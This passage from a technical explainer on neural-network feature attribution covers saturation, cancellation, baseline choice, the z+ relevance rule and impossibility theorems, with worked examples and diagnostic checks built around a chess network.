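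| Method | Score of q | Score of p | p after dividing by the larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (occlusion) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The gradient is proportional to the weights, which are 3 for q and 1 for p. Integrated Gradients raises both features from 0 to 1 at the same rate, so q contributes three times as much as p at every step. The method measures each feature's share in reaching the threshold, while removal tests whether the output would stay the same without the feature. These can differ greatly. If q had a weight of 30 and the threshold were 30.5, p would still be essential, but its share would be only 1/31.

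Rescaling a heatmap so that its highest score is 1 removes the size of the scores and keeps only their ratio. This makes p look minor, at 0.33, and a cut-off at half the maximum would delete it.

If q were a queen and p a pawn, this model would produce the pattern in Mücke and Pfahler's checkmate, where four gradient-based methods gave the essential pawns low scores, but that doesn't prove their network works this way. Their masks seem to explain raw class scores, and the raw score in this model is the number inside σ. Removing q lowers it by 30 and removing p lowers it by 10, so occlusion would also score q three times as high as p. But occlusion matched the essential chess pieces closely on average. The explanation would therefore hold only if the chess network applied the threshold internally, before the final score. This is plausible in a network with several layers, but nobody seems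 to have checked.

### Saturation

When a model's output has levelled off, the gradient can be zero for every feature. For example, if f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the sum is above the cap of 1, so both gradients are zero, even though removing x₁ would halve the output. Integrated Gradients assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

If x₂ is also 1, the features are redundant and occlusion gives both zero as well, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each 1/2.

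Saturation affects the plain gradient, input times gradient and basic layer-wise relevance propagation. A steep threshold has much the same effect as a cap. If the first model multiplied by 100 instead of 10, removing either feature would still lower the output by about 1, but the gradient for each feature would be smaller than 10⁻¹⁹.

Lee and colleagues' hand-built AND network shows the problem under controlled conditions. It has ten inputs and outputs "true" only if all of them are true. When several are false, changing one to true does not change the output. Input times gradient had an average error of 0.094 on this network, no better than a blank mask, whose error would be about 0.092 if all input combinations were equally common (this calculation is not in the paper).

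On trained networks, input times gradient had an error of 0.066, compared with 0.044 for Integrated Gradients. Its error on the hand-built OR network was much larger. Saturation can't explain this, because even a blank mask would have had an error of only about 0.092 there too. The importance scores must have been far too large.

### Cancellation

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose the staircase light, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, follows the formula

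$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$$

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can both assign zero importance to essential features. For example, suppose a light is on only when exactly one of two switches is up. When both are up, the light is off, and putting either one down would turn it on, so both are essential. But as Integrated Gradients moves both switches from 0 (down) to 1 (up), the gradient for each falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because each switch adds 1 if it goes up first and subtracts 1 if it goes up second, and the two orders count equally.

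The light is off when both switches are up and also when both are down, so completeness requires the switches' scores to add up to zero. The switches play identical roles, so each must get zero. The plain gradient and removal instead give each switch −1.

Cancellation can also happen inside a network. In Lee and colleagues' test, one feature suppresses another and the gradients vanish. On trained networks, sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.068 on this test, about the same as Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.108 for input times gradient. DeepLIFT's optional RevealCancel rule is designed to expose such conflicts between features.

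Grouping pixels can also make the effects of features cancel out. If a patch contains one feature that raises the output by 2 and another that lowers it by 2, covering the patch doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero.

### Coarse maps

Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM usually take their maps from a late layer, because late layers respond to whole objects and early ones to edges and textures. The map is a small grid, often 7 by 7 cells, which the software then stretches over the whole image.

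In a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, a square feature 15 pixels wide is much smaller than one of these cells, so even a map with all its weight in the correct cell would put only 22% of that weight on the feature. Two features in the same cell can't get different scores. An earlier layer with a 56 by 56 grid has cells of 4 by 4 pixels, but Domeniconi and colleagues note that maps from such layers tend to be noisy and less specific to the class.

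In Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network, Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that supported the answer, but stretching its map to the size of the image blurred it and lowered its precision. The patches in those images were fairly easy to find, and the same blur would be a bigger problem for a small feature.

LIME can be coarse for a different reason, because it gives every pixel in a segment the same score. In Zhang and colleagues' test, its result depended on which program divided the image into segments. It failed with Felzenszwalb's method and passed with the other two programs, but at a stricter F1 threshold of 0.6 it passed only with SAM.

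Coarse maps can't explain the low scores of the chess pawns, because all four methods in that example score each square separately.

### A baseline that matches the feature

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients give a score of zero to any feature that already has the baseline value, so they couldn't mark empty chess squares. They also give zero to a black object in a photograph when the baseline is black.

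In Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting test, the black baseline caused the opposite error. Integrated Gradients and occlusion marked parts of the dark grey background as important, even though those parts had no effect on the answer. Presumably, if one of the coloured patches had been black, a black baseline would have made it disappear from the mask. Zhang and colleagues also show photographs in which Integrated Gradients highlights different objects depending on the baseline.

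Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two baselines for Integrated Gradients on tabular data, one setting every feature to its average and the other setting every feature to its minimum. The average baseline generally did worse. It gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is average, however much the model depends on that feature. But Bilodeau and colleagues caution that without detailed knowledge of the data and the model, we can't know in advance which baseline is right.

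The path from the baseline to the input can also cause an essential feature to receive low importance. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer every prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with one particular Chinese character. They measured roughly what share of each method's positive scores fell on that word. In the more heavily trained of two versions, the share was 1.00 for removing one token at a time, 0.67 for sampled Shapley values, 0.37 for LIME and 0.04 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients probably gave the word a low share because a straight path between a blank and a word passes through inputs that don't correspond to any word, an explanation they take from earlier research. In the less trained version, no method gave the word a share above 0.08, and they don't explain why.

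### Backward rules that ignore later layers

Some methods change the rules of backpropagation to produce cleaner masks, and in doing so lose information from the network's last layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain how this happens with the z⁺ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, known as α1β0, all use this rule. It passes relevance r from each unit i to the units j in the layer below, in proportion to their positive contributions:

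$$r_j=\sum_i\frac{[w_{ij}h_j]^+}{\sum_k[w_{ik}h_k]^+}\;r_i$$

Here h is a lower unit's activity, w is the weight of a connection, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. In effect, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form C = cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

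$$Cv=c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the starting vector, which specifies the class to explain, can change only the overall scale of the mask. Rescaling the mask removes this effect.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the one for class B with all of it on the second. After one layer, the explanations are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five, they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002).

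A mask of this kind can't show that the last layers rely on a faint watermark to decide the class. If the early layers respond only weakly to the watermark, it will get a low score.

Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the α1β0 masks for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They also compared the masks for the correct class and a random class on 200 photographs. The structural similarity between the two masks was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

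DeepLIFT was the only modified method tested that avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When this feature was removed, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is closely related to the gradient, also avoided the problem. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and methods that only change the input don't have this particular problem.

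Many users of relevance propagation apply the basic rule to the last, fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule to the convolutional layers. On the classifier VGG-16, this combination made the masks change with the class, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The finer details still didn't depend on the class.

Guided backpropagation fails in a different way, because it removes negative values during the backward pass. According to Sixt and colleagues, a 2018 theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues indicated that it tends to reconstruct the input. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend this idea to more methods, including those that use the z⁺ rule. They prove that for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units, the mask approximately copies the input.

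A hidden unit is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the input. The ordinary gradient adds the weight vectors of some active units and subtracts those of others, so they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the subtracted vectors, and the rest sum to a vector that points roughly in the direction of the input.

Zheng and colleagues interpret such masks as showing the input information the model uses for its decision. Their theorem gives a reason to doubt this interpretation, because a network with random weights hasn't learned to use any information. But the theory can't fully explain why the chess pawns received low importance. A copy of a chess position would mark every piece equally, but guided backpropagation marked the king and queen much more strongly than the pawns.

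Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code for the weight-randomisation test. The bug kept guided backpropagation's masks identical even after the early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, randomising the last layer still left the masks unchanged, so the main criticism stands.

### When the model does not use the feature

A low score can also be correct. The network that learned to classify two images by the shapes near the edge did not use the shapes in the centre, so a faithful mask would leave the centre blank.

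Lee and colleagues give a larger example with pictures of geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one dataset, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the other, some objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, so the background was a clue to the class. For convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its weight on the object in the first dataset but only 53% in the second. DeepLIFT and input-times-gradient showed almost the same drop.

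Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to rely on the background. This is the most likely explanation, and it means the lower scores were probably correct. Replacing the backgrounds and measuring the change in the output would have confirmed this explanation.

The results for vision transformers are harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients put only 68% of its weight on the object, even when the backgrounds were uninformative. The transformers may have relied more on the background, or Integrated Gradients may work less well on them.

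### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A score of zero doesn't show whether the model ignores a feature or the method missed it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model.

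If a model f has a single feature x with value 1 and baseline 0, completeness fixes the score of x at f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Score of x | Effect of a small decrease in x |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 | 0 | none |
| f(x) = \|2x − 1\| | 0 | the output falls twice as fast as x |
| f(x) = min(1, 2x) | 1 | none |

The first two models have the same score but behave differently near x = 1. The first and third behave the same there but have different scores.

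The main theorem covers any two kinds of behaviour near the input that a user might want to tell apart, such as whether or not a model responds to small changes in a feature. In that example, the user correctly detects a response at one rate and correctly finds none at another. If both rates have to hold for every model in the class, they can't add up to more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

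The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The class of models must also be able to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

This matters because people often read a low score as proof that a feature has no effect. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

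They also tested the idea on ordinary trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each feature, they asked whether increasing it would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

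The image result is less damaging than it sounds. The test changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, while most people use a mask to find an object or region. A method could fail this test and still find the right region. (This objection is not in the paper.)

The theorems leave several possibilities open:

- For a linear model, all the methods in their experiments recover the model's behaviour exactly.
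- The plain gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes.
- The proof doesn't cover yes/no inputs such as the squares of a chess board. The staircase light shows that a similar problem can occur there, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give its switches the same zeros as switches that aren't connected to anything.
- The theorem concerns changes near the input, while removal resets a feature to its baseline. In the one-feature models above, the score is exactly the effect of removal.
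- Researchers can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and measure what happens.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs the last approach needs. Let L be the fastest rate at which the output can change, δ the range over which the feature varies, and ε the smallest change worth detecting. With n random tests of one feature, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

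If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests give a 92% chance (this arithmetic is not in the paper). By the paper's estimate, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 tests for ten features that vary together. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for a few suspected features.

### How to find the cause

When an essential feature gets a low score, researchers can narrow down the cause by running these checks in order:

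1. Check the rule behind the correct mask. Does it really make this feature essential, or could another feature do the same job? The rule and the attribution method should also refer to the same output, such as a raw score or the chosen class.
2. Remove the feature and measure that output. If it hardly changes, the model may not use the feature, or it may have a substitute. The altered input should stay as close as possible to the training data.
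3. Remove pairs of features. If removing either one has no effect but removing both does, they are redundant. A board with 20 pieces has 190 pairs, which is manageable, but three pieces that can all do the same job require testing some of its 1,140 triples.
4. Change the baseline. If the feature gets a high score only with a different baseline, its value was probably too close to the original one.
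5. Compare different kinds of methods, and for methods with modified backward rules, also compare the masks for two classes. If these are nearly identical, the method is probably ignoring the later layers.
6. Build a small model by hand with the suspected cause and run the method on it. If the method fails there too, the cause is sufficient to produce the error, although the trained network may have a different problem.

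The small models show roughly what to look for in the fifth step. In the last row, the lamp is on when A is on and C is off, so f = A(1 − C).

| Case | Removal | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feature p beside a strong one | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| One of two redundant features, min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One switch of the staircase light, both up | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
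| Switch C, which has to stay off | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each method gives a score of zero in at least one of the four cases. The gradient is zero for the redundant features, removal gives zero for those features and for switch C, and the other two methods give zero for the staircase switches and switch C.

The first check is easy for the chess pawns, because removing either one lets the king escape. The second would take only two more runs of the network, one without the f4 pawn and one without the g2 pawn. If the "checkmate" score fell sharply both times, the network would be using both pawns, and their low importance scores would be errors in the attribution methods' output.
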